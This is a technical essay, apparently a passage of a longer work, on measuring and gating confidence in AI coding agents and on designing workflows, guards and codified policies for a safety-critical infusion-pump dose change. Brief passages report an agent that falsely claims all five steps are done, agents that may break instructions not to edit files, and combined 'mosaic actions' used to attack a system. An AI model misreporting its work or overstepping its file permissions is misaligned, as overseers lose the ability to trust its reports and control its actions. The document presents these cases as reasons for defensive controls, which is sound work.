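AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong patches make 24 pairs. The correct patch scores higher in 12 pairs, the wrong patch scores higher in 2, and the two tie in 10. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

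Suppose the agent gives every patch a score of 0.6. Since 60% of the patches are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But their resolution is also zero and their AUROC is 0.5, so they don't help a reviewer decide which patch to open first. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, compare this to a forecaster in Los Angeles, where they suppose it rains ten days a year. Forecasting a 2.7% chance of rain every day gives an ECE of almost zero but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

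One remedy is the skill score, the fraction by which a Brier score improves on that constant forecast. For the ten patches, it is (0.24 − 0.225) / 0.24 ≈ 0.06. Virk and colleagues report that Germany's weather service considers a forecast good at skill scores as low as 0.05.

### What recalibration can repair

A team that has known outcomes can correct a miscalibrated score. The usual method is Platt scaling, which adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

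log(new odds) = a × log(old odds) + b.

The team chooses a and b to fit the known outcomes. For the ten patches, a is 1 and b is about −0.81, which divides the odds for each patch by 2.25. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 0.8. A score of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2, which become 2 to 3, or 0.4. Both new scores match the observed accuracy, so the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.20, while the skill score rises to 0.17.

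The AUROC is still 0.71 because Platt scaling preserves the order of the outputs when a is positive. It therefore cannot separate a correct patch from a wrong one with the same score. A score that ranks patches well but is poorly calibrated is thus much more useful to a team than the reverse.

### Early measurements

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which scored a language model's answers by the probability the model assigned to each being correct. The paper also showed that an added output could predict whether a model knew the answer before it gave one. The claim that models mostly know what they know has held up fairly well, though code has proved to be a hard case.

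Spiess and colleagues tested three models of the time (GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2) on writing short functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Among line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. Before rescaling, hardly any of the confidence scores predicted correctness better than a constant forecast equal to the overall share of correct outputs.

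Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but part of that improvement did not make the score more useful. If a score has almost no relation to correctness, the best fit moves every output's score close to the base rate. The ECE then falls, even though the score still does little to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". After rescaling, the best skill score was 0.15, for functions, and rescaling barely helped with bug repair.

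They also tried applying a correction fitted on one set of tasks to another. Between two sets of function-writing exercises, average skill fell only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12. When a correction fitted on line completion was applied to function writing, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than a constant forecast. For the pump, this suggests that a correction fitted on one kind of change could make the scores for another kind worse than having no scores.

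Those models are long obsolete, but the difficulty with repairs remains. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes a single Platt correction as effective for many code-writing tasks but unreliable or untried for repairing and revising code. It suggests that whether a revision is correct often depends on a few local edits, which a score for the whole output can miss. Changing the pump's dose check is this kind of revision.

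### A score from inside the model

A language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it calculates the next token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the finished answer is correct. Training the probe requires examples with known outcomes but does not change the language model.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared a probe with several other scores. The study used a small, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which answered questions rather than writing code. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. The study is useful for comparing the methods, but it gives no reason to expect the same numbers from a coding agent.

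Their probe took the 2,304 hidden-state numbers at the end of each answer, multiplied each by a fitted weight, added them up and converted the total to a probability. They trained it on about 75,000 automatically graded answers. For models whose hidden states are inaccessible, they also trained classifiers on only the text of the passage, question and answer. The table covers 10,705 further answers, 81% of which were correct.

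| Score | AUROC | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier score after Platt scaling | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Same model, asked to judge in a separate call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
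| Self-score written with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0% |

A team that looked only at the original ECE would choose the self-score over the probe. The self-score, much like the Los Angeles forecast, barely varied. It took only 8 distinct values, with nearly all the answers at one value, and a threshold of 0.5 accepted 91% of the wrong answers. The probe's scores were too low, but Platt scaling corrected this almost completely without changing their order. The original Brier scores didn't show the difference either. The probe's was 0.16, the same as a constant forecast's, and the self-score's was slightly better at 0.15.

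The model evidently contained information about its likely errors that its stated scores did not convey. It is less clear how far this extends. On the 164 validation questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 and the separate judging call's was 0.66, too close to separate with so few questions. A larger model might also state its confidence better than a 2-billion-parameter one. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study.

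### A gate on 1,000 outputs

A confidence gate lets a system act only on cases where such a score meets a threshold, and the system abstains on the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the system acts on. Raising the threshold usually makes the accepted outputs more accurate but sends more work to people.

Take 1,000 outputs and the probe's results. About 810 are correct and 190 are wrong. To reach 95% accuracy among accepted outputs, the gate accepts those that score 0.53 or more on the original scale:

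| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 590 | 31 | 621 |
| Sent to reviewers | 220 | 159 | 379 |
| All outputs | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Reviewers see 159 wrong outputs among the 379 the gate sends them, more than twice the roughly 72 they would have seen in 379 outputs chosen at random.

In the table, the gate accepts 73% of correct outputs and 16% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. The ratio for GPT-5.2-Codex's high scores was only about 1.3. The tasks are too different to compare the two ratios fairly, but a ratio of 4.5 is fairly useful evidence. It is still far too weak for the dose check, since 31 of the accepted outputs are wrong. At a target of 97%, the gate accepts 382 outputs, about 11 of them wrong, and reviewers have to read the other 618.

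Some of this reviewing is unavoidable, however good the score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the minimum. If a fraction μ of all outputs is wrong and the team will tolerate a fraction α among those it accepts, the gate must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

Even if every output the gate withholds is wrong, it has to withhold enough to bring the error rate among the rest down to α. For the 1,000 outputs, with μ = 0.19 and α = 0.05, the minimum is about 147. The probe withheld 379, which is 232 more than the minimum, because it ranked the outputs imperfectly.

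GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of its tasks. With the same 5% tolerance, even a gate with a perfect confidence score would have to withhold 63% of its patches. A gate therefore saves little review work when the agent is often wrong. It saves more when the agent rarely fails, provided the score can still identify those failures.

### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on past outputs might do worse on the next batch by chance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee that accounts for this chance variation. The method works with any score, any model and a limited number of past cases.

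The team first defines a loss, a number that says how bad each result is. For a gate, the loss can be 1 if the gate accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise. The team then takes n past outputs with known outcomes, called the calibration set, and finds the lowest threshold λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set at that threshold, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the loss the team will tolerate. With 1,000 past outputs, B = 1 and α = 0.03, the condition becomes (k + 1) / 1,001 ≤ 0.03, where k is the number of wrong outputs the gate accepts, so k can be at most 29. The gate in the table accepted 31 wrong outputs, so the team must raise the threshold slightly. The chance that the next output is both wrong and accepted is then at most 3%.

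The extra 1 in the condition counts the next output as wrong and accepted. If the next output is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 outputs, its expected loss is their average loss, which the condition keeps below 3%.

The guarantee is easy to overstate because the 3% is a share of all outputs, including those sent to reviewers. If the gate accepts about 60% of outputs, this corresponds to an error rate of around 5% among those it accepts. The guarantee is also an average over both the random choice of the calibration set and the random next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. It doesn't give the probability of error for one particular patch to the pump.

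Limiting the share of errors among accepted outputs requires a different method. The guarantee in Angelopoulos and colleagues requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. The number of accepted errors has this property, but their share does not, because a higher threshold might remove correct outputs and leave the wrong ones. Without this property, the actual loss can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can extend to other losses if the choice of threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding one case to the calibration set would hardly change the threshold.

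Kotte puts an upper limit on the error rate among accepted outputs by adding a safety margin to the observed rate. Suppose the team fixes a threshold in advance, and the gate accepts 621 outputs, of which 5% are wrong. The simplest margin, at 90% confidence, is √(ln 20 / (2 × 621)) ≈ 4.9 percentage points. The team can claim an error rate of at most 9.9%, or about 8.3% with a tighter formula that uses the observed variance. Claims about much rarer failures need far more data.

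This approach has worked on small programming problems. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) tested its method on short Python exercises with a tolerance of 20%. The method refused 30% of the tasks, while a threshold on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, refused more than 80%. Both kept errors within the tolerance, so refusing fewer tasks saved work. A medical device would need a much lower tolerance.

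### When the next case is different

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Random draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes this assumption as a limitation of the original method because real data may violate it. The pump manufacturer would violate it by calibrating a gate on two years of routine changes and then using that gate on the company's first dose rule for premature babies.

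Kotte tested what happens when the assumption fails, using tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions, but not programming. He calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in 16 combinations where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The gate exceeded its error target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't solve the problem at any of the seven adjustment speeds he tried. A stricter monitor that received the true outcome of every case certified none of the 16, which is safe but leaves all the work to the reviewers.

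Alves and Vermeersch also tested their probe, without retraining, on six new question-answering datasets. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but accuracy among answers accepted at the 0.5 threshold fell from 95% to 88%. When they chose a new threshold using the new answers, the gate could accept only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, about a third of the earlier share. This was partly because the model got only 65% of the new questions right.

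Campos and colleagues ran a comparable test on code with two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program was correct. The table compares the AUROC for a trained probe and for the probability the model assigned to "yes", which needs no training. LiveCodeBench contains algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

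| Test | Qwen3-Coder: probe | Qwen3-Coder: "yes" | gpt-oss: probe | gpt-oss: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language as in training | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.859 | 0.696 |
| Different programming language | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

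The probe clearly leads on familiar work but loses most or all of that lead elsewhere. This is less encouraging than the result for question answering, where the probe stayed ahead on all six new datasets. The models and tasks both differ, so it's hard to say why.

Campos and colleagues also looked for a signal that would transfer better. They copied parts of the model's hidden state from its judgment of one program into its judgment of another, and searched for the part that switched the answer between "yes" and "no". A probe on just this part, six numbers per program, predicted when Qwen3-Coder's judgment would be right in a new language with an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.67 for the ordinary probe. It gave no reliable advantage on gpt-oss, and no method for predicting the judgment's reliability transferred well between the two benchmarks.

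These AUROC figures also pool programs written for many different problems, so a method can score well just by detecting which problems are hard. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, in a new language, every method's AUROC for program correctness was between 0.58 and 0.64. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) supports this concern. Its probe predicted success from the request alone, before the model had written any code, so the prediction could not have depended on a mistake in that code. Request length accounted for a small part of the signal.

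The manufacturer could still use these scores to recognize hard problems, for example to see that the dose change needs an expert while a new alarm message probably doesn't. But if the agent offers two versions of the dose check, one of which confuses pounds with kilograms, the scores would be only a little better than a coin toss at choosing between them.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

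Companies that sell access to the strongest models usually don't reveal the models' hidden states or token probabilities. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) instead use a surrogate, a second model whose token probabilities are available. The surrogate receives the agent's instructions, context and proposed action, and a program calculates a score from the surrogate's token probabilities. The method needs no extra training.

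The score can take several forms. One is the probability the surrogate assigns to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct. Another is the probability it assigns to the exact values in the action. A third subtracts the value's probability without the user's request:

log P(value, given the full context) − log P(value, with the request withheld).

Suppose the agent sets the pump's limit to 350 units, which appears throughout the old code. The surrogate might give 350 a high probability with or without the new request, so the difference between the two probabilities would be small. A value that became likely only because of the request would score higher. The "yes" probability tends to be better at detecting an action that is wrong as a whole, and the other two measures are better at detecting wrong values.

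On 139 solutions to difficult programming problems, the surrogate's "yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues used a large open model as the surrogate for this test, but most of their other results come from small ones. The surrogate's advantage over stated confidence was much smaller across five sets of tool-using tasks, averaging only 0.022, though it was probably not zero.

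Zhao and colleagues made a more informative comparison by taking both scores from the same model, Qwen3-32B. They compared the confidence it stated as a number from 0 to 100 with the probability it assigned to its verdict. The probability had the higher AUROC on all six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of them. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how they obtained the score. This supports the finding from the 2-billion-parameter model that a stated number loses much of the available information.

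Agreement between repeated samples did poorly for a different reason. Two of the agents produced the same action in 94 to 96% of repeats, so there was little disagreement to measure. For those agents, agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the surrogate. For agents whose actions varied more, agreement did about as well as the surrogate.

Using the surrogate as a gate gave modest improvements. Accepting only the highest-scoring half of actions raised accuracy among them by 5 to 16 percentage points on naturally occurring errors. Zhao and colleagues also tried showing the score to the agent after each step. On a set of command-line tasks, success rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, and replacing the score with random numbers did significantly worse. On another set, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers worked just as well. Without a comparison to random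 numbers, an improvement in the agent's results is therefore weak evidence that the score is informative.

Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader could judge from the available text. They also found that some scores reverse their meaning on certain tasks. When the correct value is unusual, the surrogate assigns a higher probability to the usual but wrong one. The correct dose limit for premature babies could easily be unusual. A team can detect the reversal only by comparing scores with known outcomes from similar work.

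### A record that an assessor could examine

For the pump's assurance case, the evidence would be the record of past scores and outcomes. The manufacturer would have to build this record from its own changes, separated by type, because corrections and thresholds transfer badly. If it switched models, it would need a new record and would have to retrain any probe, because a probe's weights fit one model's hidden states.

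The record also depends on what the team counted as correct. In most studies of code, "correct" means that the program passed its tests, so a calibrated score gives the probability of passing similar tests. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work measured confidence on general tasks or on whether code functions properly, not on security. A pump could pass every test of its dose check and still accept commands from an attacker, and a score calibrated on those tests would not reflect that risk.

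Once the gate is running, reviewers normally see only the outputs below the threshold, so errors above it could go unnoticed for months. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review some high-confidence outputs. Choosing these at random gives the team a running estimate of the gate's error rate and helps it notice when the work or the model has changed.

Such a record is easiest to build for frequent, routine changes. The manufacturer might collect hundreds of outcomes for screen text and log formats in a year, but only a handful for dose calculations. The score would then have the least support for the changes where a mistake could kill a patient.

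## The view that safety belongs in the system around the agent: decomposed workflows

Some safety engineers would design both the pump and the work on it so that a wrong dose calculation does no harm, however likely the agent says the calculation is to be right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to safe AI. They think attempts to make the model itself trustworthy are intrinsically difficult and usually produce little credible assurance.

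Safety engineers took this view of people long before they applied it to agents. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint et al., 2025) describes two responses to human error. The person approach is to blame an individual and prescribe training or discipline. The system approach is to assume that people will keep making mistakes and to change their surroundings so that mistakes are rarer and do less damage. If a nurse connects the wrong tube, for example, the hospital can retrain the nurse or buy connectors that fit only the right tube. Retraining a model is the equivalent of retraining the nurse. A pump manufacturer that rents its model from another company can rarely do that, but it can change its own pump and procedures.

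### A simple guard around a complex function

When a learned system plans a drone's route, nobody can prove that the route will always be sensible. But a small separate program can monitor the drone's position and speed, and take over when the drone gets too near the edge of its permitted area. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 20 metres to stop. A half-second delay adds 5 metres, so the program must act at least 25 metres from the edge. Engineers can test a program this simple and prove it correct by conventional methods. The claim that the drone stays inside its area then depends on that program, the position sensor and the brakes, and hardly at all on the route planner.

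Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call such a program a guard and call the region it enforces a viability domain. A few external measurements are often enough to define the region. Nuclear plants, for instance, set limits on pressure, temperature and flow without detailed sensing of the reactor core. A guard is appropriate when a result is hard to construct but easier to check, and a drug dose fits that description fairly well.

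*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps machine learning out of the guard in its worked example, because the guard needs stronger assurance than the component it watches and learned parts could make the guard's behaviour impossible to verify. The template also requires an effective recovery action to bring the system back into the permitted region. Recovery is harder for a pump than for a drone that can land. Stopping the pump ends an overdose, but it also cuts off a drug that may be keeping up the patient's blood pressure. A guard could instead lower the rate to the limit and sound an alarm. Either action needs its own hazard analysis, as does the fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay that Bloomfield and Rushby use as an example.

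The simplest guard for the pump would enforce the old fixed limit of 350 units per hour. That would still allow a 10 kg child, whose limit is 50, to receive seven times the limit. The guard therefore has to use the patient's weight. But if a nurse enters it in pounds instead of kilograms and the guard reads the same stored value as the main software, both will apply the wrong limit. The manufacturer could instead have the guard take the weight from a bed scale or ask for it again on a separate screen.

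Engineers call several layers of protection "defence in depth". Suppose the main software commands an overdose once in 10,000 hours of use, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those commands. If the two failures are unrelated, a patient receives an overdose once in 10 million hours. But suppose 1% of the bad commands come from an incorrect patient weight that the guard also uses. Overdoses then occur about once in 910,000 hours, or 11 times as often. Perfecting the guard's code would reduce this only to once in a million hours, while giving the guard a separate source for the weight would prevent most of the overdoses.

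The same difficulty arises if one agent writes both the dose check and the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot assume two components will fail independently, even when separate teams develop them. They have little doubt that using separate teams improves reliability, but find it very difficult to say by how much. A cautious manufacturer would have its own engineers write the guard and give the agent no access to the guard's files.

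A guard also protects only against hazards for which someone has specified a limit. A maximum dose is easy to specify, but no obvious limit would catch a confusing alarm message. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in their position paper that correctness is hard to specify or check when a general-purpose model does work such as programming. For most of the pump's code, the manufacturer must therefore rely on the process that produces it.

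### Dividing the work into steps

A decomposed workflow splits a job into steps with defined inputs and outputs, and checks each output before the next step begins. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), ordinary code controls the order of the steps and calls the model only within them. In one example, the code chooses the next step by testing whether a memory reading exceeds 0.9. Because the model isn't involved in that choice, the same reading always leads to the same step.

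Each output has fixed fields and types, and ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit. This stops formatting errors from spreading, but a wrong value can still have the right format. A weight of 154 fits a field for numbers from 1 to 300 whether it means kilograms or pounds. If the type includes the unit, programmers have to convert the weight where it enters the system, and reviewers know where to look for the conversion. A missing weight also needs its own value, so that no program treats it as zero. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, gives similar advice about an agent's instructions. When a developer skips an optional input, the harness should record a default that people can inspect, rather than leave the agent to make a guess they can't see.

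The team sets a pass condition for each step before the work starts. Where possible, ordinary software checks that condition using a prover, a test run or a written rule. That software, rather than the agent, should also record that the step passed. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that completes only the first and last of five steps and reports all five as done. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) contains a similar warning about a code translation tool that records the agent's reported status as the outcome.

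The agent that writes the code should not be able to change the tests used to check that code. Thoughtworks recommends enforcing this kind of limit through tool access. A checking agent with read-only access cannot quietly repair the code it is reviewing, but an agent can easily break a written instruction not to edit files.

The workflow saves a checkpoint after each step that passes. *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) shows how this works with two agents. A translation agent converts old scientific code and repairs it until it passes a series of checks. Only then does a profiling agent examine how fast the new code runs. Instead of conversing, the agents pass on saved code, validation reports and workflow state files, all of which a person can read later. The profiling agent may also edit the code to make it faster, which makes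 the earlier validation report out of date. A workflow for safety-critical software would have to run the checks again after any such edit.

If a later step exposes a mistake, the team rolls the files back to the last good checkpoint. The team can't undo a dose that a patient has received, so a person must approve any irreversible step before it happens. Thoughtworks would reserve human approval for such steps and for changes that affect many components. People who must approve every trivial action soon stop paying attention.

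### The pump change from requirement to release

Bloomfield and Rushby list eight stages of critical-systems engineering, from a description of the environment to the finished assurance case. The table compresses them into six steps for the pump's weight-based limit.

| Step | Who does the work | What it hands on | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A clinical safety engineer | A numbered rule: at most 5 units per hour per kilogram, with its clinical source | A missing unit, range or source, or a second clinician's objection |
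| Hazard check | The safety team, with suggestions from the agent | A list of hazards, each linked to a requirement that removes or reduces it | A hazard with no requirement |
| Design | The agent | A contract for each procedure, and a list of the files to change and of every component that uses the weight or the limit | An unlisted component that uses either value, or a contract that the safety engineer rejects |
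| Code | The agent | The changed files and a proof report | An unproved obligation, or an edit outside the listed files |
| Test | Testers who have not seen the code | Tests, results and the exact version they ran on | A failed test, or a requirement with no test |
| Release | A named person | The signed software and the completed assurance case | An open hazard, a missing report or a refusal to sign |

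During the hazard check, someone asks what happens if a nurse enters the weight in pounds. A 70 kg adult would be entered as 154, and the limit would rise from 350 units per hour to 770. No requirement covers this, so the engineer returns to the requirement step and adds a comparison with the bed scale.

The agent then writes the design and the code. The prover rejects its first draft and accepts a later one. The workflow should limit the number of attempts and call a person when the agent reaches the limit, because each wrong draft is another chance for an imperfect check to accept an error.

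Testers working from the requirement check the case of a premature baby who weighs 2.5 kg. The limit should be 12.5 units per hour, but the contract takes the weight in whole kilograms, so the software rounds 2.5 up to 3 and allows 15 units per hour, which is 20% too much. The proof still holds, because the mistake is in the contract from the design step. The team rolls back to the checkpoint before that step and discards the code, the proof report and the test results that followed.

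Mistakes found late waste a lot of work, which is a reason to put human attention near the start. Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) describe a four-phase workflow that does this at the communications company Infobip in *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*. They report from their experience as practitioners that errors in research and planning can compound in later phases, and that correcting generated code can leave it bloated and fragile. They acknowledge that they have no metrics for how well the workflow works.

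Aviation provides stronger evidence for early review. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that missed some hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the requirements did not properly address a fault in a single sensor. But this record comes from slow, expensive checking, much of it by human reviewers, so a manufacturer that used agents to speed up the later steps could not assume the record would hold.

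### How errors add up over ten steps

A real project would divide these steps further. With ten steps, each of which independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Now add a check that catches 90% of wrong outputs at each step and never rejects a correct one. After a rejection, the agent tries again until an output passes. On each attempt, the chance of a correct output is 0.95, and the chance of a wrong output that slips through is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

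0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 0.9948,

and over ten steps, 0.9948¹⁰ ≈ 0.95. The improvement from 60% to 95% requires only about half a step of extra work on average, because most outputs pass the first time.

A single check at the end does surprisingly well in this arithmetic. If it also catches 90% of wrong results, and the agent repeats the whole job after each rejection, about 94% of accepted results are correct. The average job then takes the work of 15.7 steps instead of 10.5. The bigger problem is that a final check would probably miss more errors, because a wrong unit is much easier to spot in a one-page requirement than in a finished release. If the final check caught only half the wrong results, 75% of accepted results would be correct.

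Even with a check at every step, about one job in twenty ends with a wrong result and ten passing reports. That error rate is far too high for dose-limit code, so the manufacturer would still want stronger checks on that code and a guard inside the pump.

Much longer chains are possible when errors are easy to outvote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Even at an error rate of one in a million moves, a run that long would fail about 65% of the time. The system treated each move as a separate step, sampled several answers for it and chose among them by vote. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, and the system finished without an error. A program can easily compare short answers like these, but two good designs for a pump's alarm module might have almost nothing in common,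 so it is much less clear what a vote between them would mean.

### Shared errors and faults at the joins

Voting solved the puzzle because the errors in different samples were unrelated enough. The 95% figure for ten checked steps depends on a similar assumption, which often doesn't hold in software projects.

Some dependence between steps helps. If every step fails on the same 5% of jobs, the other 95% finish without an error, so the workflow succeeds 95% of the time with no checks. Dependence between the agent and its checker lowers the success rate. Suppose a fifth of the agent's errors come from a misreading that the checker shares and so never catches. If the checker still catches 90% of the others, it catches 72% overall, and success over ten steps drops from 95% to 86%. The team might not notice the drop, particularly if it measured the checker by planting ordinary bugs in correct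 code.

Faults also arise where separately checked parts meet. Thoughtworks describes an agent that renames a field called discount_rate in a billing service. The billing service passes its tests, but two other services still use the old name and stop working. In the pump, an alarm module might still compare the rate with 350 after the dose check has changed. The alarm would then stay silent while a 10 kg child received twice the permitted dose. The design step therefore lists every component that uses the limit. Thoughtworks proposes that the harness search all the connected services, pause for a developer's approval, and then update and test the services together. Thoughtworks acknowledges that this works when the dependencies are known and the harness has access to them.

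Changes that are each harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Bellay and colleagues call these mosaic actions and discuss them largely as a way to attack a system, but a team could produce them by accident. One change to the pump might keep the last weight in memory after a power cut, so that treatment can resume quickly. Another might let nurses skip the weight screen when the pump already holds a weight. Both sound sensible and could pass their tests. Together, they could cause the pump to apply a 70 kg adult's 350-unit limit to a 10 kg child who uses it next. To find this hazard, someone has to repeat the hazard check on the whole product after the changes are combined.

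Splitting a job into more steps makes each step easier to check, but it creates more places for faults to arise between steps. Five steps have 10 pairs that might interact, while ten steps have 45.

### Comparisons with free-running agents

Researchers have run few controlled comparisons between decomposed workflows and agents that choose their own steps, and the evidence so far does not come from safety-critical projects. One of the clearest comparisons, *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (Gray, Yotam and Udrea, 2025), favours the agent. It tests both approaches on translating 42 signal-processing functions from MATLAB into a language that describes electronic circuits, varying only the stage that repairs syntax errors. In the workflow version, the model received long expert instructions and followed a fixed loop with a compiler. In the agent version, it received a short prompt and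 chose when to compile, look up examples or rewrite the code.

| Model size (parameters) | Reached final test: fixed | Reached final test: agent | Passed final test: fixed | Passed final test: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.5% | 90.7% | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| 30 billion | 72.1% | 95.3% | 33.5% | 42.1% |
| 235 billion | 100% | 100% | 53.5% | 55.8% |

The agent did better at every model size, although the difference for the largest model is about as big as the variation between runs. More of the agent's translations reached the final test, but they were no more likely to pass it. At 30 billion parameters, 44% of the functions that reached the test passed with the agent, compared with 46% with the fixed version.

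These results are not strong evidence against decomposition, because the agent worked inside one stage of a fixed pipeline that ended in an independent test. An earlier agent, which gathered tool results more freely, performed worse than the fixed script and often filled its context before it wrote any code. The successful version cleared the context after each attempt and kept only a short summary. For the pump, this suggests fixing the steps and their checks while leaving the agent some freedom within each step. Gray and colleagues work for Code Metal, a company that builds such pipelines, and they used its internal data.

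*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. The effect of using a team ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to a 70% decline on planning tasks where each step constrains the next. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Much of the pump work resembles the planning tasks, since the design constrains the code and the code constrains the tests.

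The same experiments do support checks between steps. Teams whose agents worked separately, without checks on their results, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. When a coordinating agent validated the results before combining them, the factor was 4.4. A manufacturer could get those checks by running a single agent through the workflow and having ordinary software check its outputs.

Having agents follow the stages of human software development doesn't guarantee better code either. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) tested agents that worked through the waterfall stages of requirements, design, coding and testing in order. Their code was cleaner and had fewer missing parts, but it was not consistently more correct, and runtime and logical errors rose slightly. The testing stage had the largest effect. Requirements and design had little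 effect, possibly because the tasks already came with clear descriptions, which the pump's dose rule would not.

*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) found that three general frameworks for dividing work among agents produced no working program for any of the business processes in its tests, while two ordinary coding agents completed the tasks with the help of error feedback. One of the frameworks broke the work into sensible parts but never produced complete code.

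*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* comes closer to isolating the effect of the workflow. It reports runs of Claude Code with Opus 5 in both a multi-agent workflow and a simpler loop between an author and a reviewer, but only one run of the workflow and two of the loop. A pump manufacturer would need many more runs to learn how often a wrong result gets past every check.

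## Policies enforced by software, and feedback from use

A workflow controls the order of the steps, but within a step an agent can still edit the wrong file or proceed without a required approval. The manufacturer can forbid such actions in the agent's instructions or write a codified policy, which is a rule that ordinary software can use to check whether an action or output complies. Engineers who favor building safety into the system around the agent prefer codified policies. They also want the manufacturer to keep correcting its rules and tests as it learns what goes wrong in use.

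### From a sentence to an enforced rule

Suppose the pump manufacturer's procedures contain the sentence "Nobody may change dosing software without approval from safety engineering." To codify it, the team first extracts the obligation that the agent must not write to a dosing file unless a safety engineer has approved the change. It then lists the facts this obligation depends on and finds a source for each. The file's name comes from the agent's request, and the approval comes from the company's change database. The lists of dosing files and safety engineers come from records that the agent can't edit.

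Next, the team writes the rule in a decidable form, which means that a program can reach a yes or no for every possible request. "Make only safe changes" doesn't qualify, but looking up a name in a finite list does. In plain pseudocode, the rule might be:

```
rule DOSE-7, version 3
applies to: any request by the agent to write to a file

if file is in GUARD_FILES:
    DENY "the agent may not edit the guard"
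if file is in DOSE_FILES:
    change = the database entry for this task's change number
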